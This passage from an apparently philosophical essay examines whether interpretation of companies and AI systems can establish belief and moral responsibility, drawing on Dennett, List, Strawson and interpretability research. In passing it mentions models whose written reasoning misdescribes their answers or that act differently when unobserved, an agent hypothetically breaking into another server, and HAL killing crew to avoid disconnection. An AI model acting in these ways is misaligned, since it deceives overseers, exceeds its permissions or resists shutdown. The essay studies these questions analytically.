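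### How much of interpretivism does the coin defeat?

The case is a serious problem for the criterion in the table, but two of the responses are better than Strohmaier allows. The members know how the coin landed and what the announcement said would follow, but that doesn't show that they know some further fact about what each committee intended. An intention normally guides what someone does next, and these intentions guided nothing, because the committees vanished as soon as they had them. If a man announced that he would spend his holiday in Rome if a coin landed heads and in Oslo if it landed tails, and died as it landed, his family would know which city matched the result, but they might reasonably doubt that he had ever intended to go there.

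The university might treat the two outcomes differently. Perhaps a committee may appeal if another committee dissolves it, but not if it dissolves itself. It would then be important to know how the coin fell, but a clerk could work this out from the minutes and the rules. The difference would be one of official status, of the kind Ludwig uses to explain corporate talk, and wouldn't require a difference between two minds.

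Unlike neurons, people at a committee meeting give each other reasons. An interpreter who listens to them is still working out what it would be rational for somebody to do, much like someone listening to a person think aloud. Even after hearing the whole discussion, an interpretivist and a functionalist would disagree about what makes an ascription true. The functionalist requires some state of the committee to play a particular causal role. The interpretivist requires only that the ascription make the best sense of everything the committee and its members do, even if nothing inside the committee corresponds neatly to it.

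So the example defeats the strictest form of interpretivism, which lets the interpreter consider only a group's dealings with outsiders. Tollefsen comes close to this form when she says that an observer may ignore Ford's individual managers. The example doesn't refute List's evidential realism, because evidence can sometimes be insufficient. An interpretivist who gives up the strict form has to explain how much of a group's internal workings an interpreter may consider, and which parts matter most.

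### Opening up the company

In *Explaining collective agency* (2025), Fabian Corver argues that when we ascribe attitudes to an organisation, our main evidence should be what we know about the attitudes of the members who take part in its internal processes. He criticises the idea that an interpreter can ignore an organisation's inner workings just as we ignore one another's brains. On his view, interpreters can be accurate only if they examine those workings.

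The example of the directors and the filter shows why this is attractive. An outsider sees that the firm hasn't installed a filter. The firm may think the water is harmless, or it may think it can't afford one. Moen's argument adds the possibility that a director lied when she voted. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the firm will do if its profits rise, and the quickest way to choose between them is to talk to the three directors. Moen concludes that group agency is redundant, but Corver can conclude instead that the interpreter needed better evidence. Researchers already look inside firms when they can, as they did with Brown and Williamson's internal documents.

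The members' attitudes still can't be the only evidence. Under the premise-based procedure, someone who knew only what the directors thought about the filter would get the firm's view wrong. The interpreter also needs to know the voting rule and whether the firm acts on its results. Corver's claim that interpretation is accurate only when the interpreter looks inside the firm also seems too strong, because analysts can predict Ford's discounts without ever meeting its managers. The claim is more plausible for hidden motives and disputed decisions than for routine pricing.

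The more an interpreter relies on individual members, the easier it is for Moen to challenge Corver by asking why the company needs attitudes of its own. Corver could answer that a company often keeps to a policy after everyone who voted for it has left. In that case, the members' attitudes at the time of the vote are good evidence of what the policy meant, while interpreters can predict what the members' successors will do by attributing attitudes to the company.

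Strohmaier would probably say that this is no longer interpretivism, or at least not an interesting kind, but the history of the subject suggests that it may still count. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that David Lewis responded to Davidson in 1974 with a thought experiment about a man called Karl. Davidson's interpreter had only Karl's behaviour as evidence. Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about Karl, including those about his brain, and asked how to work out from them what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers places Dennett on Davidson's side and notes that philosophers have gradually come to prefer Lewis's version.

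Lewis's question is still about interpretation, but with more evidence to interpret. Corver's proposal also adds evidence, with the advantage that this evidence consists of the members' beliefs and intentions, which interpreters already know how to handle. The proposal remains interpretivist as long as these attitudes are evidence for the best overall interpretation of the company, and that interpretation makes the ascription true. If the ascription were true only because some state inside the company had the right causes and effects, the proposal would be functionalist.

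### Reading beliefs inside a language model

Researchers can study the inside of a language model in ways that are impossible with a person or a company. They can inspect every number in the model, change any of them, and rerun the same conversation from the start. But the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on these models, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. To learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar, and may not care about it. A plain chatbot also does little besides produce text, though agents with tools now provide more behaviour to study.

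One method is to train a probe, a small separate program that receives part of the model's internal state, but not the text that produced it, and classifies that text as true or false. The model represents each sentence it processes as a long list of numbers, or vector. The simplest probes multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the vector had only two numbers and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. A sentence that produced the vector (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and one that produced (1, 4) would score 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. If true sentences nearly always score above zero and false ones below, the model's internal state contains information about which sentences are true.

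This doesn't yet show that the model believes anything. A real vector may have 10,000 numbers, which gives a probe so much freedom that it can usually sort a few thousand sentences perfectly even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. Similarly, someone with a long enough key can find a game of chess in random dots. Researchers can guard against this by testing the probe on new sentences. But even a probe that passes may be detecting something that tends to accompany truth, such as a confident style.

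Better evidence comes from changing the internal state and seeing how behaviour changes. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When researchers altered that activity so that the probes showed a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. The internal state therefore carried information about the board and guided play. Behaviour alone might have suggested that the network kept track of the board, but it could not have shown where or how.

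Other researchers have edited what looks like a belief. They found the part of a language model, GPT-J, that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted that part so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The model then also advised travellers who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But the new belief, if it was one, was oddly narrow, because the model didn't mention the Eiffel Tower when asked to name a tower in Rome. A person who believed that the tower had moved to Rome would connect the two whether asked about the tower or about Rome.

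Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding when an internal state is enough like a belief. The state should be accurate, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to get things right. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It should be uniform, with the model representing truth in the same way across different subjects. And the model must use the state to produce its output. A state can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The Othello network's representation of the board does well on use, while the edited Eiffel Tower belief does badly on coherence.

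These standards have something in common with both sides of the dispute. Accuracy and coherence resemble what Davidson's charity and List and Pettit's rationality conditions demand of an agent as a whole, but here they apply to a state inside the agent. Use is a causal role, which is what functionalists care about. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations of truth. They recommend looking for such representations in language models because the behavioural evidence is limited and researchers have good access to the models' internals. An interpretivist can take this advice without changing her view of what belief is, much as Corver asks her to take the members of a company into account.

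So far, probes reveal much more about a model's beliefs than about its goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answers. They can look up where Paris is, but they have no list of a model's true desires. Even for beliefs, they can look up only the facts, and a model may believe something false. The difficulty with goals is serious because, as Chalmers says, a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

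Another method, the sparse auto-encoder, doesn't need a list of answers. It breaks a model's internal state into millions of separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. In 2024, researchers who applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the features seemed to have a clear meaning, although Claude did the interpreting. But a feature usually corresponds to a concept, and the same concepts are active in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is in whole sentences and sometimes includes goals, but researchers have found that it often misdescribes what led to the answer.

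Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a system that would list an AI's attitudes as they arise. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He wrote in January 2025 that no broad and reliable technique for this existed, and he expected the work to take decades. He also suggests that the entries need not be beliefs and desires in the full human sense, since even a thermostat plausibly has a goal and represents the temperature. Such a log could therefore be useful to people who disagree about whether AI systems have minds.

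### Past success and new conditions

Suppose an observer talks to Block's machine for an hour on each of a thousand evenings and never gets a foolish answer. She ascribes beliefs to it, and her predictions keep coming true. One evening she stays an extra minute, which would not be a new situation for a human being, but the machine has nothing to print because its table stops at sixty minutes. She could not have discovered this limit from the thousand conversations, only by learning how the machine works.

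More trials of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Gervais and Nay's agent never swapped its task for a different one, but we can infer very little from that about what it would do if it found a way to finish the job by breaking into another company's server. Varying the conditions widely gives better support, since an ascription that holds across many different obstacles is less likely to depend on any one of them. But deciding which variations matter usually requires some idea of what produces the behaviour.

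We have some idea of what happens inside other people, even though we rarely examine their brains. A traveller in an unfamiliar country can predict that the people there will look for shelter in a storm, because their brains, bodies and needs are much like those of people at home. Herrmann and Levinstein note that language models share neither our architecture nor our evolutionary and cultural history, so we can't make the same assumptions about them. Companies are more like people in this respect. An analyst who knows nothing about Ford's procedures still knows that it consists of people who want to be paid and who can go to prison for fraud. If a war closes half its factories, she can predict a good deal about its response, although she has never seen it in that situation.

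For an AI system, probes and similar methods may eventually provide some of this background knowledge. But they face the same problem. For example, a probe that correctly sorts statements about capital cities might not work at all on statements about what the model will do when nobody is checking, which are the ones its users would most like to know the truth about. That is why uniformity across different kinds of statements is an important standard.

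## What does responsibility require beyond predictable agency?

Suppose that a company or an AI system has passed every test so far. The intentional stance predicts its behaviour in a wide range of conditions, and what researchers know of its inner workings supports the ascriptions. Then it does some harm. The case for blaming it might run as follows:

1. The best way to predict what the entity does is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.
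2. So the entity is an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own.
3. The entity did the harm on purpose.
4. So the entity is responsible for the harm.

Interpretivism lets us infer 2 from 1. List would also make this inference, although for him 1 is only evidence for 2. We reach 3 by using the same method to ascribe a particular intention, and by assuming that the harm was the entity's own act, which can be hard to determine. Inferring 4 from 3 requires another premise, such as "any agent that does harm on purpose is responsible for it".

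Whether this premise is true depends on what "responsible" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), talk of collective responsibility usually covers both causing a harm and being blameworthy for it. The premise is true if "responsible" means only that the entity caused the harm, but a storm can be responsible in that sense too. If it means that the entity is accountable, the premise is false.

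### Agents that nobody blames

An entity can be an agent by both Dennett's standard and List's without being accountable for what it does. When a dog bites a postman to drive him out of the garden, the bite is no accident, and anyone who knew that the dog wanted him gone could have predicted it. The owner may shout at the dog or send it to a trainer, but neither she nor the postman expects it to justify itself or apologize. A baby who pulls her grandfather's hair because she enjoys his yelp is also an agent by both standards, and she isn't accountable either.

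Responsibility doesn't rise in step with agency, even if both come in degrees and dogs and babies are a little responsible. A man with the delusion that his neighbour is pumping gas into his flat can still have language, long-term plans and a vast stock of ordinary beliefs, and the delusion makes him easier to predict than most people. He will seal the windows, and if that fails he may attack the neighbour. As Dennett observes in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), we stop treating a man as accountable when we declare him insane, though our other dealings with him may hardly change. Such a man is predictable but lacks something else that most adults have and that responsibility requires.

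Others may want to keep the premise because, without it, there may be a responsibility gap when a company does serious harm and none of its staff did anything very wrong. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person bears the responsibility that a human being would bear for doing the same. List takes such gaps seriously, but warns against inferring that an entity is responsible merely because calling it responsible would close one. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which nobody is to blame, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. An unwelcome gap shows at most that some of our views need revising. List credits the philosopher Hein Duijf with pointing out that we could then deny that there was a gap, expect more of the individuals, or count the organisation as responsible.

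So the premise has to be narrowed to say that an agent is accountable for harm it does on purpose if it also has certain further capacities. Philosophers disagree about what these are. Even if they agreed, someone would still have to find out whether a particular company or program has them.

### Dennett's six conditions

Dennett himself asked for more than the stance. The English philosopher John Locke had called "person" a forensic term, one that we use to assign actions and their merit. Dennett asks how a person in this moral sense, who has rights and responsibilities, is related to a person in the metaphysical sense, an intelligent and conscious being with feelings. He collects six conditions that philosophers have proposed for being a person and accepts each of them on some interpretation:

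1. A person is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to a person.
3. Being a person depends partly on others' taking a certain stance towards one.
4. A person can take such a stance in return.
5. A person can communicate in language.
6. A person is conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious.

The first three conditions together define an intentional system, and they exclude very little. An ivy plant "seeks" the light around a corner, and a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into "thinking" it is spring, so it blossoms. Dennett would rather call a tree a negligible intentional system than set a threshold that excludes it.

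The fourth condition requires an entity to have beliefs or desires about beliefs and desires, which makes it a *second-order* intentional system. Dennett received a letter about a dog that wanted her owner's armchair. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. Habit might explain this without any intention to deceive, as with a dog that whines at the door. But Dennett does count a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest as a second-order system. The trick is a rigid instinct, but explaining why it works requires mentioning the false belief it produces in the predator. Nobody blames the bird for lying, so this condition is not enough for responsibility either.

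Communication requires a further kind of intention. Dennett, following the philosopher Paul Grice, holds that speakers mean something only if they intend their audience to respond partly because it recognises that intention. If a man leaves a broken plate where his wife will see it, she may learn that their daughter broke it, but he hasn't told her so, because his plan works even if she never suspects he had one. In 1976 Dennett denied that people communicate with computers in this strong sense. A machine runs a program in Fortran, an early programming language, without recognising what anyone intends. He left open that later computers might differ, and an assistant that has to work out the purpose of a vague request comes much closer to meeting this standard.

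Dennett's sixth condition is the one that connects personhood with blame. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, he holds that a person is responsible for an action under some description only if she is aware of it under that description. Suppose someone has swapped the vials, and a nurse unknowingly injects a patient with poison. She knows that she is giving an injection and can say why, but she has no reasons to offer for poisoning anybody, though she may still have to answer for what she ought to have noticed. Only those who can give reasons for what they do can be argued into or out of doing it, and Dennett holds that someone who can't listen to reason on some matter can't be responsible for it. This explains the case of the man with the delusion, since no argument about the gas will move him.

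People can also reason with themselves. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act. A smoker who wants to stop being moved by her craving isn't a wanton. Dennett says she can work on herself as she would on a friend, with arguments, threats and bribes. A company can do something similar. If the directors of a bank decide that it has become too keen to lend to people who can't repay, they can rewrite the bonus scheme that encouraged those loans.

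Dennett doesn't claim that his six conditions of personhood are sufficient. They describe an ideal that nobody fully meets, and any threshold would be arbitrary. He also finds a paradox in blame, because evidence that someone freely did what he knew to be wrong is also evidence that he isn't a person. We regard someone as a person partly because we can see him as rational and as abiding by principles of justice, and evidence of such wrongdoing counts against this. Dennett concludes that nothing could settle the doubt about whether the wrongdoer is a person.

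Dennett's doubt seems too pessimistic. One wrong note doesn't show that a pianist can't play. Similarly, when someone who normally respects other people's property steals a bicycle, his usual conduct is good evidence that he could have left it alone. The doubt is more serious for an entity that hardly ever acts on moral reasons, because its good conduct may be accidental.

### Deep Blue and HAL

Two decades later, Dennett (1997) applied these ideas to machines in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, which MIT Press republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the crew and faces disconnection by the fifth. Dennett compares it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match.

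Dennett credits Deep Blue itself with winning that game against Kasparov. While its own king was under fierce attack, it took the time to capture a stray pawn, which its designers would never have dared to do. The designers deserve congratulations, as Kasparov's teachers would have if he had won, but the machine found the moves. Dennett says, however, that Deep Blue's "skeletal" beliefs and desires are "not quite" enough for the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

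A chess program that can't cheat has no way of doing wrong, so it is hard to see from chess alone what else responsibility requires. Chess programs are therefore a weaker counterexample to the missing premise than the dog, which bit someone. Dennett imagines a wider world, where a grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life, and we might blame one who refused. To face such a choice, Deep Blue would need to know far more about the world, and it would have to monitor and change its own habits of thought. It would have to become a higher-order intentional system, with beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires, which Dennett calls a necessary precondition of moral responsibility. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but only by following a fixed policy that it can't examine or criticise.

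Dennett does not list feelings among the requirements for responsibility. The law doesn't excuse a murderer for being cold-blooded, and Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be as guilty as anyone. Dennett requires only a little understanding of the human condition, because we hold many people responsible even though they are very bad at imagining themselves in someone else's place.

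The essay ends by considering what might excuse HAL. HAL might have gone insane, or its training might have amounted to brainwashing. Dennett's test for brainwashing is whether the agent can still think for itself, which means being open to new evidence and rational persuasion. HAL might also have acted under duress, since the crew was going to disconnect it and it may not have understood that they could switch it on again. Unlike the other excuses, duress assumes that HAL was rational and had an overwhelming reason to act as it did. All of these excuses assume that HAL is the sort of thing that could be guilty, unlike a thermostat that lets the pipes freeze.

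### Judgement, information and control

List and Pettit ask for less introspection than Dennett does. List treats three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for being "fit to be held responsible", a phrase that he borrows from Pettit:

- *Moral agency.* The entity is an intentional agent that can make normative judgements about its choices, that is, judgements about what is right or wrong, and can act on them.
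- *Relevant information.* It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- *Free choice.* It has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

The firm with three directors and a dirty river illustrates these requirements. The firm must be able to judge that it would be wrong to go on polluting, and to change what it does because of that judgement. It needs test results from the river, or a reasonable way of getting them, so it can't escape blame by refusing to test. But it has an excuse if a laboratory has sent it convincing forged results. It must also be able to control whether it pollutes. If a flood bursts the sluice gates and carries the waste into the river, the firm hasn't chosen to release it.

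List thinks control requires that the agent had alternatives and that its own intentional states made the difference to what it did, which rules out spasms and flukes. He thinks companies can meet both requirements, for instance when a board considers a safer plan and rejects it. Frankfurt has argued that responsibility doesn't require alternatives at all, and List leaves the exact form of the condition open. Many philosophers think that people could be responsible even if physics determined everything they do. On that view, a program wouldn't fail the condition merely because each of its steps follows from its code and inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dennett argued in 1984 that the freedom worth wanting for moral responsibility is compatible with determinism.

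Companies may make moral judgements, but it is doubtful whether those judgements guide them. List points to compliance departments and ethics committees, but even a committee's best reports can go unread. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) argues that people can at least potentially submit to the discipline of evidence and reasoning, while in organisations those with a stake in the outcome are always distorting beliefs, plans and their execution. It concludes that organisational intentionality "lacks overriding rational control". This contrast overstates how rational individuals are, since they also believe what suits them, but it does suggest checking whether evidence affects a company's decisions. If a company's safety officers regularly lose to its sales managers whatever the evidence, we can predict its behaviour well enough, but its official judgements about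 safety don't guide it.

Altner adds that some groups, which he calls pathological, are set up in a way that makes them meet the requirements of rationality but fail those of moral agency. For example, an investment company's charter might oblige its managers to maximise returns and forbid them to consider anything else. If the company gathers information carefully and pursues returns consistently, it is an excellent intentional system, and more predictable than a firm that sometimes gives up profit out of decency. But its managers can consider a complaint that the company is ruining a town only if the complaint might affect returns. The company doesn't meet List's conditions for accountability, though the people who wrote its charter may well be accountable. Altner traces the problem to an ambiguity in organisations generally. People treat them as agents with responsibilities, but also as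 tools to redesign or break up when they don't serve their purpose.

### Managing people and quarrelling with them

The philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the feelings of people who hold one another responsible. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he points out that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are what Strawson calls "reactive attitudes", which respond to the good or ill will that people show us. They belong to what he calls the participant attitude, in which we deal with someone as a fellow member of a relationship.

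The alternative to the participant attitude is the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take it towards small children, some people with severe mental illness and, for a while, even ordinary adults when we are tired of arguing with them. Strawson distinguishes two reasons for withholding resentment. We excuse a particular act if, for example, the man was pushed, and go on treating him as before, but if he is deeply deluded we may exempt him from the participant attitude altogether. Strawson holds that we can fight or negotiate with someone while taking a wholly objective attitude towards him, but can only pretend to reason with him.

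We can take the intentional stance towards an agent whether we resent it or merely manage it. A police negotiator may work out what a hostage-taker believes and wants, and choose her words to get him to come out. She is treating him as a rational agent and managing him at the same time. Advertisers do the same with customers, and people do it with dogs when they lure them into a car with a biscuit. So even when the intentional stance successfully predicts what a company will do, taking it doesn't commit us to resenting the company. Dennett also distinguishes the intentional stance from a "personal stance", whose object must be able to reciprocate.

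The philosopher Gary Watson, in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, *attributability* and *accountability*. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what she values, so that we can judge her by it. Watson's example is a woman who betrays her own ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a risky but more rewarding one. We may think her timid, but she owes nobody an explanation. Accountability involves other people, who make demands on a person and may impose sanctions if she ignores them. Because sanctions hurt, fairness requires that she had a reasonable chance to avoid them, which is a good reason for List's conditions about information and control.

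Interpretation comes much closer to establishing attributability than accountability. An interpreter can find evidence in a company's conduct that it is ruthless. We can even say, as Dennett does, that Deep Blue's win was its own, although it is a stretch to call the numbers it used to rank positions its values. None of this shows that anyone may fairly demand better of the company or the machine.

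### "Accountable" in two senses

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that artificial agents can be morally accountable without being responsible. Whether something counts as an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders don't require it to have beliefs, desires or feelings, and they call the result a mindless morality.

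They call an agent "accountable" if it is the source of a good or harmful effect. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is accountable, and in their terms a moral agent, but it isn't morally responsible because the search is a game to the dog. If a program does harm, they propose to modify it, cut it off from the network or delete it, none of which involves asking it for a justification. They use "responsible" for what Watson and most other philosophers call "accountable".

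After an accident, it is useful to know which part of a system to repair or remove, and we can work that out without settling whether the part has a mind. But the proposal doesn't support blaming a program. Its definition of a moral agent may also be too broad. A colony of bacteria responds to its surroundings, changes by itself, can become resistant to a drug that used to kill it, and does plenty of harm. By this definition, it seems to be a moral agent at some level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders could accept that, but then "moral agent" would mean very little.

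Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, proposes an intermediate status for agents that can do wrong without being responsible for it. If Tommy destroys Marvin's house, how we judge this depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe, a human being or an AI system. Semler calls something a *deontic* moral agent if its actions can be morally wrong, and a *responsible* moral agent if we can also properly hold it responsible for them. This distinction helps to identify genuine responsibility gaps. A hurricane leaves no such gap, because it does harm but no wrong.

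| | Status that falls short of openness to blame | Openness to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | Attributability: the act expresses what the agent values | Accountability |
| Floridi and Sanders | Accountability: the entity is the source of the good or harm | Responsibility |
| Semler | Deontic moral agency: the entity's acts can be wrong | Responsible moral agency |

Semler argues that an AI system could in principle be a responsible moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience. This is compatible with Dennett's sixth condition, because the self-consciousness it requires is the ability to question one's own reasons. But Semler denies that existing systems qualify, on the grounds that they have no mental states, even by interpretivist standards, and only minimal moral competence, because they lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

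The claim about mental states is the more vulnerable of the two. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think interpretivism plainly implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. Their case has grown stronger since Semler submitted the thesis in January 2025, because in the web-server experiment of 2026 an agent kept to its task through repeated failures. The claim about moral competence doesn't depend on the claim about mental states, since an agent can work around every obstacle to its goal and still be no more open to moral reasons than the investment company with the single-minded charter.

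### Tollefsen's shortcut

Every author so far has added something to the intentional stance, but Tollefsen's work suggests that this may be unnecessary. In *Interpreting Organizations*, the rational point of view that makes an organisation interpretable is already "a locus of authority and responsibility". If so, anyone who successfully interprets a company has found something responsible, and the opening argument has no gap.

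Whether Tollefsen's argument works depends on what a rational point of view involves. If it is only a standpoint from which an entity's behaviour makes sense, then the dog that bit the postman has one, because it saw the postman as an intruder, but having one doesn't make the dog responsible. Tollefsen means a standpoint for deliberating, and predicting an entity's behaviour isn't enough to show that it has one, since we can predict the dog without supposing that it deliberates. On either reading, the argument needs a further premise to get from prediction to responsibility. Tollefsen could follow Davidson and deny that creatures without language have beliefs, so that only deliberators are interpretable. This would make her argument consistent, but the missing premise would then be part of the definition of interpretation, and an observer would have to establish much more before claiming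 to have interpreted a company.

Tollefsen (2003), in *Participant reactive attitudes and collective responsibility*, takes another route, which she describes as roundabout. She begins, like Strawson, with how people respond to a collective, instead of first settling what kind of thing it is. On her reading of Strawson, the reactive attitudes justify holding individuals morally responsible. She argues that they extend to collectives and justify holding them responsible too. For example, a customer can resent Samsung for selling her a dangerous phone and later forgive it.

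Someone who has kicked a printer will usually admit, once calm, that it was silly, while someone who resents a tobacco company for lying about addiction tends to resent it more after reading the documents. This counts in Tollefsen's favour, because it shows that resentment of companies is more than a passing mistake. But an attitude can survive reflection and still rest on a false presupposition. Resentment presupposes that its target could have shown us more regard, and the practice Strawson describes includes exempting those who couldn't. If a company turned out to be unable to take anyone's complaint into account, it would be a candidate for exemption, like the deluded man. The reactive attitudes are therefore a good guide to what we should look for in a company, but they don't show that the company has it.

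Altner raises a related objection. If reactive attitudes respond to good or ill will, theorists who extend these attitudes to groups must hold that groups have a will. Yet most of these theorists explain a group's action simply as the product of its beliefs and desires, which are also all that the intentional stance ascribes. Altner thinks this explanation captures motivated activity in general but leaves out the part of the will that deliberates and takes control. Adapting an idea from the philosopher David Velleman, he proposes that a group acts autonomously when it aims to act in ways that make sense to it in light of its practical identity, its conception of what sort of group it is.

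### Moral beliefs or a better predictor?

An observer might try to close the gap between predictable agency and responsibility by also ascribing moral beliefs to an agent. Suppose an AI agent that buys cloth for a clothing company stops using a cheap supplier after reading that children work in its factory. The observer ascribes to the agent the belief that it is wrong to profit from child labour. She may have discovered a moral judgement, or only a convenient way to predict the agent's orders.

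An observer who thinks a purchasing agent refuses some suppliers because it believes their practices are wrong can test that explanation against others. The agent may be following a rule against suppliers on some list, so she can offer it an unlisted supplier that locks its adult workers in at night. Or it may believe only that its owners would disapprove, without caring whether the practices are wrong, so she can arrange the purchase so that, as far as the agent can tell, nobody will ever check it. If the agent still refuses, gives the same sort of reason and accepts the higher price, the moral belief predicts its behaviour better than the rule or the fear of disapproval does.

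An interpretivist has to take this result seriously, since she has no grounds for holding beliefs about right and wrong to a stricter standard than other beliefs. So she would reject the choice between a moral judgement and a better predictor. List would call the result good evidence of moral agency. Semler could ask for moral understanding, which includes some grasp of *why* child labour is wrong. More questions would help here too, because an agent that understands the reason should be able to explain how a teenager helping in her parents' shop is different.

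Interpretation might therefore establish that an entity meets List's first condition. It can also help with the others, since an interpreter has to work out what the entity knew and which options it had. But it can't establish that an entity meeting these conditions is a proper target of blame, because that is a moral claim, which no prediction about the buying agent could confirm or refute. The claim is plausible, since it is hard to say what else we require of an adult before we blame her. But someone who thinks blame makes sense only if its target can feel guilt will reject it, even if they agree with the interpretivist about every order the agent will place.

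### Can an entity fake being open to reasons?

Dennett's and List's accounts both depend on openness to reasons. Pettit calls an entity *conversable* if others can address, challenge and persuade it by giving it reasons. According to List, conversability distinguishes how we engage with a well-organised company from how we engage with an animal, which we can influence but not by argument. He holds that a company is conversable if it responds to reasons as a whole, by whatever mechanism. This is his reply to the possible objection that a company only borrows its conversability from the people who speak for it. On his view, an AI system would just need a different mechanism.

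Companies could fake conversability long before computers could. A complaints department may answer every letter with sympathy and good arguments, while nothing it learns reaches the people who make decisions. The company's later actions would reveal this, even if more letters wouldn't. If hundreds of customers show that a heater is dangerous, and the department agrees with each of them but the company keeps selling it, the customers have conversed only with the department.

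A chatbot that apologises and promises to do better may be in a similar position. If it keeps no memory of the exchange, it will behave the same way with the next user. Being easily swayed doesn't show conversability either. Gemini came to treat itself as Qwen because a prompt said so, although the prompt gave it no reason to believe this. A conversable agent must yield to good objections, resist bad ones, and act later on what it has conceded. The buying agent could pass such a test if, once persuaded that a boycott would leave the children worse off, it changed its policy for similar suppliers but ignored a salesman who merely repeated himself.

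If an entity passed every variation of the test that anyone could devise, an interpretivist would have no reason to call its conversability fake. A critic like Block would still want to know how it produced its answers, because his table of stored conversations could include an hour of moral argument in which the machine resists the weak points and accepts the strong one. The person arguing with it would have changed nothing, since the programmers wrote the concession in advance. An AI agent that records what it has learned and acts on it the following week can be changed by argument. But its owner may be able to delete the record overnight, and anyone who had obtained a promise from the agent would then have to start again.

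## When is a harm the entity's own act?

An entity may meet every condition for being open to blame and still have had nothing to do with a particular harm. To blame it for that harm, we also have to show that its attitudes caused the harm in the right way. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that defenders of corporate responsibility have left out this requirement. They grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have their own beliefs and intentions and perhaps even feelings, then ask whether this would be enough to blame an oil company for a particular spill.

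### The robber, the Don and the vat

Suppose someone has sprayed the word "ugly" on a Mondrian in a museum. Thousands of visitors are capable of responsibility, but that is no reason to blame any one of them. Finding a visitor who wanted to damage the painting would not be enough either. Bhargava and Velasquez describe a man who intends to rob a shop but arrives to find that someone else has already robbed it. We may criticise him because he wanted the robbery to happen and would have committed it himself, but it was not his act.

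According to one argument, theories of corporate minds describe only a "corporation in a vat". A brain kept alive in a vat might have murderous wishes without being a murderer. Similarly, an oil company may have been indifferent to spills, and we can criticise its indifference, but to blame it for a particular spill we still have to connect the indifference to that spill.

A defender of corporate responsibility could answer that the company's own members caused the spill, whereas the man outside the shop had no part in the robbery. The reply is a story about a Mafia Don who has brooded for days about murdering a man called Sollozo. He wants the pleasure of doing it himself, so he hasn't ordered anyone else to. At a wedding he sees Sollozo and plans to kill him as the guests move to the reception. Before he can, the toddler in his arms, who was accidentally given a real gun and thinks it is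 his toy, shoots Sollozo dead. The toddler caused the death but isn't to blame for it, and the Don didn't murder Sollozo, even though he wanted him dead.

Suppose a company's board decides to release untreated waste next week to save money. Today, a technician who doesn't know about the decision accidentally leans on the wrong lever and releases the waste. The company had the intention and one of its members caused the release, but the release didn't carry out the intention. The company may deserve blame for placing the lever badly, but that is a different and usually lesser fault.

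Even when someone's intention causes a harm, the harm may not be their own act. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that he loosens his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Bhargava and Velasquez use a more doubtful example, in which a customer begs a friend to punch a rude barista. They hold that the customer is responsible for pressuring his friend but not necessarily for the punch, even if he knows that the friend has a hot temper. That seems too lenient, since the law often treats someone who urges another person to commit a crime as a party to it.

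On their view, the customer would be responsible for the punch only if he could make his friend act, for instance by coercion or hypnosis. A company might seem to have this power over its staff, because it pays them and gives them orders. They object that the company's orders come from its members, so the entity receiving the order would also be giving it. But an engineer who follows the board's instructions may have had no say in them. An order also makes sense when the same person gives and receives it. A member of parliament who votes for a tax, for example, has to pay it like everyone else.

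### What would excuse a company?

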